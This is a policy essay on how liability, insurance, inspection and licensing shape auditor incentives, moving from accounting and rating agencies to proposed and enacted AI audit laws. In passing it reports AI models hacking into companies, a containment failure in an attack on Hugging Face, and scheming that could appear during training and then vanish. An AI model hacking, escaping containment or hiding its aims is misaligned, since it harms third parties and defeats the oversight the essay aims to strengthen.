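American investors can also sue under Rule 10b-5, a federal ban on fraud in securities trading. *The Changing Landscape of Auditor Litigation and Its Implication for Audit Quality* (Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2018) traces the narrowing of these suits to *Central Bank v. First Interstate*, the 1994 case in which the Supreme Court stopped investors from suing people who only helped with a fraud. A year later Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which required investors to present strong signs of intent before they could see internal documents. In 2011 the Supreme Court held in *Janus* that only the person or firm with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. An auditor can still be sued over its own opinion, but it is harder for investors to hold it responsible for the client's accounts.

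Since the 1995 Act, investors have brought fewer suits against auditors each year, courts have dismissed more of them, and settlements have recently shrunk. *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability* (Honigsberg et al., 2020) concludes that better audits can't fully explain this, and reports strong evidence that *Janus* significantly reduced auditors' exposure.

The legal standard may matter less in the largest cases. Park (2017), in *Auditor Settlements of Securities Class Actions*, examined 554 class actions filed between 1996 and 2007 over restated accounts. The standard did not affect the size of auditors' settlements, which varied with the company's market value and whether it had gone bankrupt. Park attributes this to judges reading narrow rules generously when an alleged fraud is large, and concludes that the evidence doesn't show a need for strict liability, under which an auditor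 would pay even if it was not at fault. But his cases predate *Janus*, and a study of settlement sizes can't show how many investors never sued.

Germany makes auditors liable for negligence but caps what they pay. Before July 2021 the cap was €4 million per audit of a listed company, even for gross negligence. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Impact of the FISG for Auditors in Germany* (2021), the reform that followed Wirecard's collapse raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence. The old cap was about 0.2% of the €1.9 billion missing at Wirecard and the new one would be about 0.8%, so removing the cap for gross negligence changes far more than raising it does.

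The reform came too late to apply to the audits of Wirecard. Investors suing EY have also met procedural obstacles. Heuking (2025) reports that a Bavarian court kept their claims out of the model proceedings, in which German courts decide questions common to many investors.

### When damages change an auditor's decision

In the worked example from the second section, the auditor loses 30 on average by reporting an error. If it conceals the error and someone exposes this, it loses V + R = 250 in business plus L in damages. The example has so far left out that a court may dismiss the claim and that an auditor can't pay more than it has. The table shows how these two limits change the break-even chance of exposure.

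| Damages claimed | Chance that the claim succeeds after exposure | What the auditor can pay | Average damages after exposure | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | At least 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 350 | 100% | At least 350 | 350 | 5% |
| 350 | 20% | At least 350 | 70 | 9.4% |
| 350 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 8.6% |
| 350 | 20% | 100 | 20 | 11.1% |

The claim in the last row is seven times as large as the one in the first, yet the auditor has less reason to report. Raising the claim from 350 to 3,500 would not give the auditor more reason to report, because it still couldn't pay more than 100. And if nobody ever exposed concealment, no amount of damages would deter it.

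Auditors can buy liability insurance, which helps victims get paid. But if the policy covers the whole loss at no extra cost to the auditor, the auditor's average damages fall to zero and the break-even chance rises to 12%. Insurers try to prevent this by charging careless auditors higher premiums and by setting a deductible, the part of each loss that the auditor pays. Baker McKenzie warns that after Germany's reform, insurers might hesitate to cover the largest risks or might raise premiums drastically.

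### More liability for rating agencies

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers a rare chance to see the effects of a sudden increase in liability. Before the act, rating agencies had long persuaded American courts that ratings were opinions protected by the constitutional right to free speech. Investors had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and most lawsuits failed before trial.

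*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) studied the Act's liability rules for rating agencies. Section 933 let investors sue if an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation, and made it easier for the SEC to bring claims. Section 939G made agencies liable as experts for ratings in the documents companies file with the SEC to sell securities.

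The agencies responded to section 939G by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in those documents. The market for securities backed by mortgages and other loans froze, and the SEC suspended the section for such products. It stayed in force for corporate bonds, but the agencies avoided liability there too by withholding consent. Issuers could not easily replace the few agencies that dominated the ratings market, so the agencies could refuse to work under rules they disliked.

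Section 933 did take effect. To test whether greater liability improved ratings, Dimitrov and colleagues compared corporate bond ratings from before July 2010 with those from the following two years. Allowing for other factors, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. If 20% of bonds had junk ratings before, that would mean about 23% afterwards. The odds of a false warning, which they defined as a junk rating with no default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

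Investors also paid less attention to bad news from the agencies. Before the Act, a downgrade lowered a bond's price by 1.02% on average and the company's share price by 2.46%. Afterwards the falls were 0.65% and 1.25%. The bond market's reaction to upgrades did not change.

Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies became more cautious but not more accurate. An agency risks a lawsuit if it gives a high rating to a company that then defaults, but nobody is likely to sue it for giving a low rating to a company that survives. An agency can therefore protect itself by lowering its ratings, without learning anything new about the companies.

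The financial crisis complicates this comparison. Fewer companies default in a recovery than in a recession, so a junk rating given during the recovery is more likely to look like a false warning. But the results held after controls for economic conditions, and they were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small share of the market. In those industries, the odds of a false warning were 8.21 times as high after the Act as before it. Moody's and S&P had more future income to protect there, so they had more reason to be cautious. A general recovery wouldn't obviously produce that difference between industries.

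The response may depend on what the agency is rating. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of American state governments became higher and more stable after the Act. State governments very rarely default, so an agency has little to fear from rating them generously. We can learn little from either study about mortgage securities, whose ratings prompted the reform. Dimitrov and colleagues left these securities out because too much else had changed in that market.

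Excessive caution by rating agencies also harms the companies they rate. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) estimates that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment after the Act, relative to similar unrated companies.

An Australian court held S&P liable to local councils that had lost money on complex securities S&P had rated AAA. The councils had not hired S&P, just as Ultramares had not hired Touche. The judgment shows that a court can hold a rating agency to a standard of care towards investors, but it doesn't show whether later ratings improved.

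The same caution could make AI audits less useful. Suppose an auditor checks 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It warns about 9 of the dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones, so half its warnings are right. Suppose it then becomes liable for any danger it misses, and starts to warn about all 10 dangerous models and 45 of the safe ones. Now only 18% of its warnings are right, and developers and regulators may stop acting on them. Some extra caution is worthwhile when a missed danger could kill people, but the auditor should achieve it by testing more thoroughly, not by warning about everything it can't rule out.

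### What AI auditors could be liable for

METR recently raised about $71 million in commitments. If METR negligently cleared a model that then caused $10 billion in damage, taking all of that money would cover 0.7% of the loss and end METR's work. A large firm such as Accenture could pay much more. Full liability would therefore tend to drive small non-profits out of the field and leave it to firms that may also do other business with the developers.

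Victims who sued an auditor would struggle to win. They would have to show that the model caused the harm, that the audit was careless, that a careful one would have found the danger, and that the developer would then have fixed it. If they had an independent 50% chance of proving each point, they would win about 6% of the time. The harm might also come years later, after the developer had changed the model or someone else had modified a copy.

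A court would also need a standard of careful work. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely common practice. Voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST, could therefore carry legal weight even if most of the industry ignored them. Such standards would help courts judge the developer, but courts would have less guidance in judging an auditor of frontier models, because the auditing methods are so new.

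The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | When the auditor pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability for negligence | It misses a danger that a competent auditor would have found | Small auditors can't pay, and may quit or warn about everything |
| Capped liability | Same, but only up to a fixed amount | A cap that a non-profit can afford hardly affects a large firm |
| Duty of honest reporting | It knowingly or recklessly misstates what it did or found | Honest but poor work goes unpunished |
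| Protection for good faith | It fails to meet the conditions for protection | Auditors may do only what the conditions require |

A duty of honest reporting seems the best starting point for AI audits. Two competent testers can reach different conclusions about a model, but it is much easier to check whether an auditor ran the tests it described, left out a bad result, or concealed that the developer had refused access. An auditor can also meet this duty without exaggerating risks. The duty would not improve weak methods, so someone else would have to assess the quality of the work.

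The cap could also depend on the auditor's size. A limit of one year's revenue, for example, would be a serious penalty for both Accenture and a small specialist without making either responsible for the full cost of a disaster. For a large firm, the limit would have to be based on the whole firm's revenue, because the firm could otherwise put its AI audits in a subsidiary with hardly any assets.

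Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers and developers to protect good-faith auditors who follow best practice, but they insist on "avoiding a liability gap". A victim could have nobody to sue if the auditor had full protection and the developer escaped liability by pointing to the auditor's favourable report. The risk is greater where the law also shields certified developers from some claims.

Protecting auditors from lawsuits by developers over honest reports has much less of a downside, because it doesn't make auditors less liable to the public. A developer might sue over confidential information, for instance. In the worked example, suppose that an adverse report carries a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost the auditor 300. The expected cost of reporting rises from 30 to 45, and the break-even chance of exposure rises from 10% to 15%. The protection would remove this extra cost.

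### Letting insurers hire the auditors

In the essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes that the law require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would either assess the developer or hire an independent evaluator to do so. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but would not have to judge the models. The developer would stay liable for the harm it caused.

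The evaluator would then work for a company that loses money if the evaluation is too generous. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion, and a hidden flaw raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 3%. The flaw adds $20 million a year to the insurer's expected costs. The insurer would pay a few million to find out about the flaw, and could refuse to renew the policy until the developer fixed it. The developer could no longer directly dismiss the evaluator, so s in the inequality would fall.

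Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 to test electrical equipment. He also cites the American car insurance industry, which funds an institute that rates the safety of cars. In both cases insurers wanted accurate tests because their own money was at risk. But these insurers soon learn whether their tests are any good because fires and car crashes happen every day, whereas serious AI accidents are much rarer.

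The developer would still choose the insurer, and would probably take the cheapest quote. Suppose the true expected cost of claims is $10 million a year, and each of three insurers honestly estimates it at $8 million, $10 million or $12 million with equal chance. The lowest of the three estimates would average about $8.7 million, a bias like the one in the earlier example of ratings shopping. But an insurer that charged its own estimate and won would lose about $1.3 million a year on average, whereas a rating agency would collect its fee. The insurer therefore has a reason to correct the bias by charging more.

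Insurers can learn this only if the losses arrive soon enough. An insurer that mistakes a 3% yearly risk for a 1% risk still has a 74% chance of going ten years without a claim. Meanwhile, it would look more efficient than its stricter competitors and win their clients. Its managers could collect their bonuses and leave before the first large loss, just as the bankers who sold mortgage securities could.

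### Thin data and competition for clients

Weil replies that insurers have never waited for complete data. In his examples, they covered satellite launches without a history of losses, and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. An insurer can charge more where evidence is thin, so a developer could lower its premium by being more open. Policies would last a year, and a major training run or the release of a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

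Weil also cites cyber insurance as a market that grew while insurers were still gathering data. But CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* treats that market as a warning, because it took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security controls. Insurers could therefore price the risk but not reduce it. They now have a similar problem with AI, because they can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Mandatory insurance would create demand for verification, but it wouldn't by itself give insurers access to the evidence they need.

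In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) is more sceptical than Weil about competition between insurers. He cites research in which insurers underpriced risks to gain market share, or encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. He also argues that insurance adds less for small risks and faulty products, because developers already stand to lose customers over those. He would therefore limit mandatory insurance to catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and have a single specialised insurer cover the few leading developers. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure.

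Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. With five equal members, a $1 billion claim against one would cost each $200 million, so each would want the others to be careful. No developer could threaten to move to a cheaper insurer. But the developers would own the organisation that hires their auditors, and might agree to go easy on one another. A mutual would need outsiders on its board for the same reason as the audit fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed.

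Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund his paper. Brundage and colleagues list Rajiv Dattani, the METR board member, at the same company. If insurers hired the evaluators, ties between insurers and evaluators would matter as much as ties between evaluators and developers do now.

### Catastrophes that nobody can insure

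An insurer can't lose more than it has, so it has little reason to care about harm beyond that point. Suppose an insurer with $2 billion in capital covers a developer whose models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The average harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's own average loss is at most $2 million. Its premium would reflect only about 0.2% of the average harm.

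Weil accepts this limit. He expects premiums to reflect only harms that private capital can pay for, and would keep public oversight for the rest. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. He argues that the precautions against both kinds of harm largely overlap, and cites the breach of Hugging Face, in which weakened safeguards and a failure of containment led to an ordinary cyberattack. His argument is convincing for security and monitoring, but less so for a model that behaves well in every situation an insurer has seen and causes serious harm only in a new one. No earlier claim would have given the insurer a reason to test for that harm.

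Several proposals would put more money behind these risks:

- Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident.
- Developers could issue catastrophe bonds, described in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Investors earn a high return but lose their money if a predefined disaster happens.
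- Trout (2024) proposed a mandatory government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. A fee based only on computing power would be easy to set, but it would charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

Larger reserves would help victims of a disaster that society survives, but they can't compensate anyone for human extinction.

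Weil therefore also wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses. If an escaped model had a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the developer would pay $1 billion even if the model did little damage. This makes the developer pay for the risk while it still has the money. But courts would have to estimate the risk of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, much as the threat of another SEC penalty gave Andersen a reason to shred its files. Courts would need evidence from insiders who were free to report what they had seen.

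## Inspecting and licensing the auditors

The threat of a lawsuit makes an auditor careful only if someone is likely to discover its mistakes. In the United States, the PCAOB looks for them by reviewing the files of audits that nobody has complained about. It can also stop a firm from auditing listed companies. Several governments are now writing rules for AI auditors, but most of these rules cover who may do an audit and include little on checking the work afterwards.

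### How the PCAOB inspects audits

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Before that, accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. A firm must now register with the PCAOB before it audits a company listed in the United States. Each year the PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects most others at least once every three years.

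Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, mainly ones that look risky, and read the working papers on the most difficult areas rather than repeating the whole audit. They then check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. An inspector reading EY's files on Wirecard could have asked for the bank's letter about the escrow accounts without knowing whether the money existed.

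The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits but doesn't name the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. In serious cases it can fine the firm, bar individual accountants or revoke the firm's registration. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies, so an audit firm can't punish the PCAOB by withholding a fee.

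Suppose that q, the chance of exposure in the inequality, is 5% without inspection. If inspectors review a tenth of all audits and have a 50% chance of catching the concealment in an audit they review, q rises to about 9.8%, just short of the 10% at which the auditor in the earlier example reports the error. If they review a fifth of audits, q rises to 14.5%.

### Whether inspection improves audits

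For years, some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms, even though those firms audited companies listed in New York. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. Those it could inspect issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in their clients' internal controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways too, but inspection probably explains at least some of these differences.

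DeFond and Lennox (2017) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on its clients' controls. The firms also issued more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts really were misstated, which suggests that they had become better at finding problems rather than simply protecting themselves, as the rating agencies seem to have done after the Dodd-Frank Act. Their fees rose as well, so the clients paid for some of the improvement.

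The PCAOB reported that 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024 lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46% the year before. For the Big Four, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. These rates are probably higher than the rate for all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. The fall could come from better audits, a different sample or more lenient inspectors.

### Leaks, scarce firms and political control

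KPMG had been doing badly in inspections when it hired a PCAOB employee in 2015. He brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and people still at the PCAOB later leaked more. Senior KPMG staff then reviewed and improved the working papers for some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 for this and because its staff had cheated on training exams.

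The leak undermined inspection in two ways. A firm that knows the list can repair the files on it, so the inspectors see better work than the firm normally does. The firm also knows that every other audit is safe from inspection that year, so the chance of exposure for those audits falls from 14.5% back to 5% in the example. A few people who had moved from the PCAOB to KPMG, or hoped to, did this without having to bribe the head of the PCAOB or change its rules.

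An inspector that finds serious misconduct may still not dare to close the firm. Only four very large audit firms remained after Andersen's collapse, and many multinational companies would struggle to find a new auditor if another one closed. In 2005 KPMG admitted to helping clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. Prosecutors let it avoid a criminal conviction in return for $456 million and outside monitoring. Scholl writes that governments have chosen not to put large accounting firms out of business because the market is already so concentrated. He also mentions a fine of just $745,000 for the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. If a firm knows that the regulator won't risk closing it, the threat of closure adds little to L or R.

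The PCAOB also depends on the SEC, which appoints its board and approves its budget. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, and his successor, Erica Williams, left at the SEC's request in 2025, both times after a change of president. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. That provision did not pass the Senate, but the SEC later approved a smaller PCAOB budget for 2026. A new government may have good reasons to change an inspector's priorities, but audit firms that dislike strict inspections can also wait for a friendlier chairman or lobby for one.

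### Illinois requires audits, California registers auditors

Illinois was the first American state to require frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Each must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The first audits are due from January 2028, and the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

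The developer still picks the auditor, and no public body licenses the auditor. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That phrase has a definite meaning in accounting, but AI auditing has few generally accepted standards, so a developer can shop for an auditor who interprets them loosely.

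The fines are small for companies of this size. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, says they are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can impose them, through the courts. A first fine would be at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. Brundage and colleagues think an audit at their second level would cost about as much as that fine, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

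California has done almost the reverse. It doesn't require frontier developers to have an audit, but from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits there without registering with the state. The text of the law is in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It applies to audits of the controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, and it has several rules that would have helped in the cases described earlier:

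- Auditors may not evaluate systems or controls that they helped to design, as Andersen did at Enron.
- They may not have business interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An ordinary audit fee doesn't count.
- Their reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had.
- They must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years.
- They may not stop employees from reporting the firm's violations to the state, or retaliate against those who do.

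Under an earlier version of the bill, an auditor had to wait 12 months after an audit before working for the company it had audited. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an evaluator could apply for a job at the developer the day after she finishes her report. The law is stricter about moves in the other direction. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before joining the audit team.

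Registration is also easy to get. Auditors send the state their contact details and descriptions of their services and methods, and the state publishes a warning that it does not endorse them. If the state receives a complaint about a registered auditor, it may investigate, and can then remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general. But the law doesn't set up routine inspections. Readers of an audit report never see the working papers, so they can't easily complain about missing work. Most complaints would have to come from the auditor's staff or the audited company, and a company that is happy with a lenient auditor won't complain.

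Licensed accountants can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to California's accountancy board. Accountants have much more developed rules than AI evaluators, so deferring to their profession is reasonable for independence. But those rules don't tell an accountant how to detect deception in a model.

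### California's voluntary scheme and Connecticut's pilot

California also passed SB 813, which creates a higher status for some AI auditors, that of independent verification organisation. This is a private body that a government recognises as qualified to judge the risks of AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, although Weil wrote that it had failed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, confirms the signing.

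The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how organisations can qualify and what would make them lose their status. The agency must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity as grounds for revoking that status. An organisation may take a fee from the developer it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must report every year on its methods and on any change in its funding that affects its independence.

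Developers don't have to use one of these organisations, and those that want an assessment can choose among them. If a developer is sued, having had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The bill originally offered far more protection.

Under Connecticut's pilot, according to Weil, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help developers in court without shielding them completely. With so few organisations, the state could watch each one closely. But if a developer can choose among all five, it can shop for a certificate as freely as the seller with five rating agencies in the earlier example.

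### The federal bill and Europe's code

The most ambitious American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced on July 23, 2026 (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill treats developers differently according to their size over the previous three years (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

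A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, but the auditor would not need a licence. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also be assessed by a licensed verification organisation and would have to satisfy it that its safeguards are adequate, which is a much harder question than whether it followed its own rules.

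The Department of Commerce would issue the licences. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing their methods. The department would have to revoke a licence if the organisation lost its independence, ignored its plan or used obsolete methods. It would also have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the organisation showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out.

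Losing the licence is the strongest penalty in any of these rules, since an organisation without one loses all its clients for such assessments. The penalty also applies to honest mistakes and unconscious bias, because the department doesn't have to show that the organisation knew about the problem. But it could encourage organisations to report every weakness they can imagine, much as rating agencies became too cautious when their liability rose. Requiring the recommended solution to be adequate should limit this, because an organisation that gave only a vague warning could still lose its licence.

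The bill's definition of acceptable safeguards is a bigger weakness. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and might cause $1 trillion in harm. An organisation that puts the chance of the disaster at 5% would approve it, because the expected harm is $50 billion, but one that puts the chance at 15% would reject it. Experts could easily disagree by that much about something that has never happened, so a developer able to choose its organisation could probably find one to approve the model. It would also be hard to prove afterwards that the organisation had been wrong.

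If the bill passed, it could displace the state laws, since BillTrack50 notes that it would override state laws that impose new auditing duties on AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois can designate federal audit requirements that are at least as strict as its own, so that a developer who meets them also satisfies the state's requirements.

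MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give qualified independent evaluators enough access, information and time to evaluate models that pose systemic risks. A developer may do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators, who don't need a licence. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties under the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, so it doesn't have to rely on evaluators the developer chose.

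The table compares these rules from the auditor's point of view.

| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | Who licenses it | What failure costs the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Nobody | Future business, but no licence |
| California AB 1405 | The audited company | The state registers it | Removal from the registry, referral to the attorney general |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The state designates it | Suspension or loss of its status |
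| Connecticut pilot | The developer | The state approves up to five | Any approval it would need from the state |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), largest developers | The developer | The Department of Commerce | Its licence |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Nobody | Future business, but no licence |

None of them takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, so s in the inequality stays high everywhere. The rules are meant to compensate by raising the cost of exposure. The White House Accord neither takes away the developer's choice nor raises that cost.

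### The case for competing verifiers

Hadfield and Clark argued in 2023 for "regulatory markets", in which a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the customers. The non-profit Fathom promotes a related plan for a competitive market of verification organisations, and supported SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act.

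Supporters point out that officials usually know less about AI than the companies they regulate, and that a detailed law may be out of date before it takes effect. Private verifiers can pay for scarce experts and change their tests as models change. In August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) added an argument based on the summer's hacking incidents in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three companies only when it reviewed its own records months later. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have found or disclosed these incidents if the developers had kept quiet. That is less true of the attack on Hugging Face, which also noticed it. They also expect a market for verification to draw experts from AI companies and give insurers information they can use.

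Scholl thinks the plan would repeat the failure of the rating agencies. His best point is that the government had officially recognised those agencies too, so a licence alone did not keep them honest. Penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten the firm. He adds that customers may not correct the problem. People who buy a building want it to be safe from fire, but some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others.

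The FRONTIER Act partly addresses his point, because losing a licence could destroy a verification organisation. But the department would have to notice the failure and be willing to act. If only three organisations could assess the largest developers, revoking one licence would increase the workload of the other two by half, and they might not have the staff to handle it. The department would therefore hesitate, as governments do with the Big Four. A lighter penalty, such as a ban on new clients or the replacement of a team leader, would be easier to impose and therefore a stronger deterrent.

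Random assignment would stop developers from choosing the most lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. It would if all assigned verifiers earned the same regardless of their work. But if a fund rewarded accuracy, as the Gujarat experiment did, verifiers would compete to find problems rather than to please developers. The problem with competing certifiers is therefore that developers choose among them.

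### Legal shields and the value of a certificate

Early versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a certified developer would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care if someone sued over injury or damage. The court would have started by assuming that the developer had been careful, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise.

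Such a shield makes a certificate more valuable, so a refusal costs the developer more. If a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages and a certificate would halve this, a refusal costs it $25 million a year, many times the price of most audits. If that loss makes the developer more likely to dismiss a strict certifier, and s rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the break-even chance of exposure in the earlier example rises from 10% to 15%. If the developer also offers a favour worth 30, the break-even chance rises to 25%. Capital rules similarly made AAA ratings valuable to banks.

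A liability shield also changes what the developer wants from an audit. A developer that must pay for any harm has some reason to want the auditor to find dangerous faults, since fixing them is cheaper than a lawsuit. Once a certificate removes much of that liability, the developer has less reason to care what the auditor finds and more reason to care about getting the certificate.

The case for a shield is that a voluntary scheme may attract nobody without one. Developers might also be more open with a certifier if they expected something in return. The presumption was also rebuttable, so a victim could have defeated it by showing that the certifier was careless. But the victim would have needed the certifier's files to show this, and could have obtained them only after starting an expensive lawsuit.

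On balance, a shield seems to increase the pressure on certifiers, especially when the developer can choose another one. No AI law has been in force long enough to test this, so the argument rests on economics and the history of ratings. The final version of SB 813 is better designed. It makes having been audited relevant in court, rather than having received a favourable result, so a developer gains less by switching to a lenient auditor. Lawmakers who want to offer more could protect developers that give auditors everything they ask for, whatever the auditors conclude. That would reward openness without giving developers more to lose from an unfavourable finding.

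### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. The government would give final approval to its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want the industry to set up an accreditation programme with different grades and specialities, so that a team qualified to test cybersecurity wouldn't automatically be qualified to judge biological risks. Until such a body exists, they want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors' work.

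Compared with California's registry, the important addition would be the power to open auditors' files without waiting for a complaint. Inspectors would need a standard to judge those files against, and AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, could supply part of one. It sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. An inspector could use it to check, for instance, whether an auditor's contract let the developer block publication. But AEF-1 doesn't settle how many ways an auditor must try to break a model before calling it safe, so an audit could meet every condition on independence and still be poor.

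Much of an AI audit would be easy to re-check if the auditor kept good records. An inspector could:

- compare the tests the auditor planned with the tests it ran and reported, to find results that it left out;
- grade a random sample of the model's answers again without seeing the auditor's grades;
- read successive drafts alongside the developer's comments, to see which conclusions became milder and why;
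- look at what access the auditor asked for, what the developer refused and whether readers learned about it;
- check who paid for the work and which staff held shares in the developer or were applying for jobs there.

The inspector should also look at what the auditor agreed not to examine. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack under a scope agreed with OpenAI. As MINT Research notes, that scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. They may have had good reasons to accept this, including the short time available. But an auditor that wanted to please a client could agree to a narrow scope and still run every test within it faultlessly.

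Repeating the tests themselves is harder, because the developer may have deleted the version of the model that the auditor tested. Apollo Research has argued that signs of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, could appear during training and disappear before the final version. An inspector could check such a finding only if the developer had kept intermediate versions of the model, along with the settings and software used in the test. A law could require developers to keep all of these for a few years. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so one failed repetition wouldn't prove that the auditor had invented a result. Inspectors would have to repeat a test many times and compare how often the result appeared with the rate the auditor found.

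A pilot in August 2026 suggests a way to repeat tests without exposing anyone's secrets. AVERI, an institute that Brundage runs, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a sealed computing environment. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran. An inspector could use the same method to ask a stored model new questions, and the developer could not prepare for them the way KPMG prepared its files.

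MINT Research describes important gaps in the pilot. The two sides could not inspect all the code, and Google's services helped confirm that the sealed environment was genuine, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model was also small enough to run on one chip. The computing added less than 5% to the cost, but lawyers and engineers needed a lot of time to agree on the terms.

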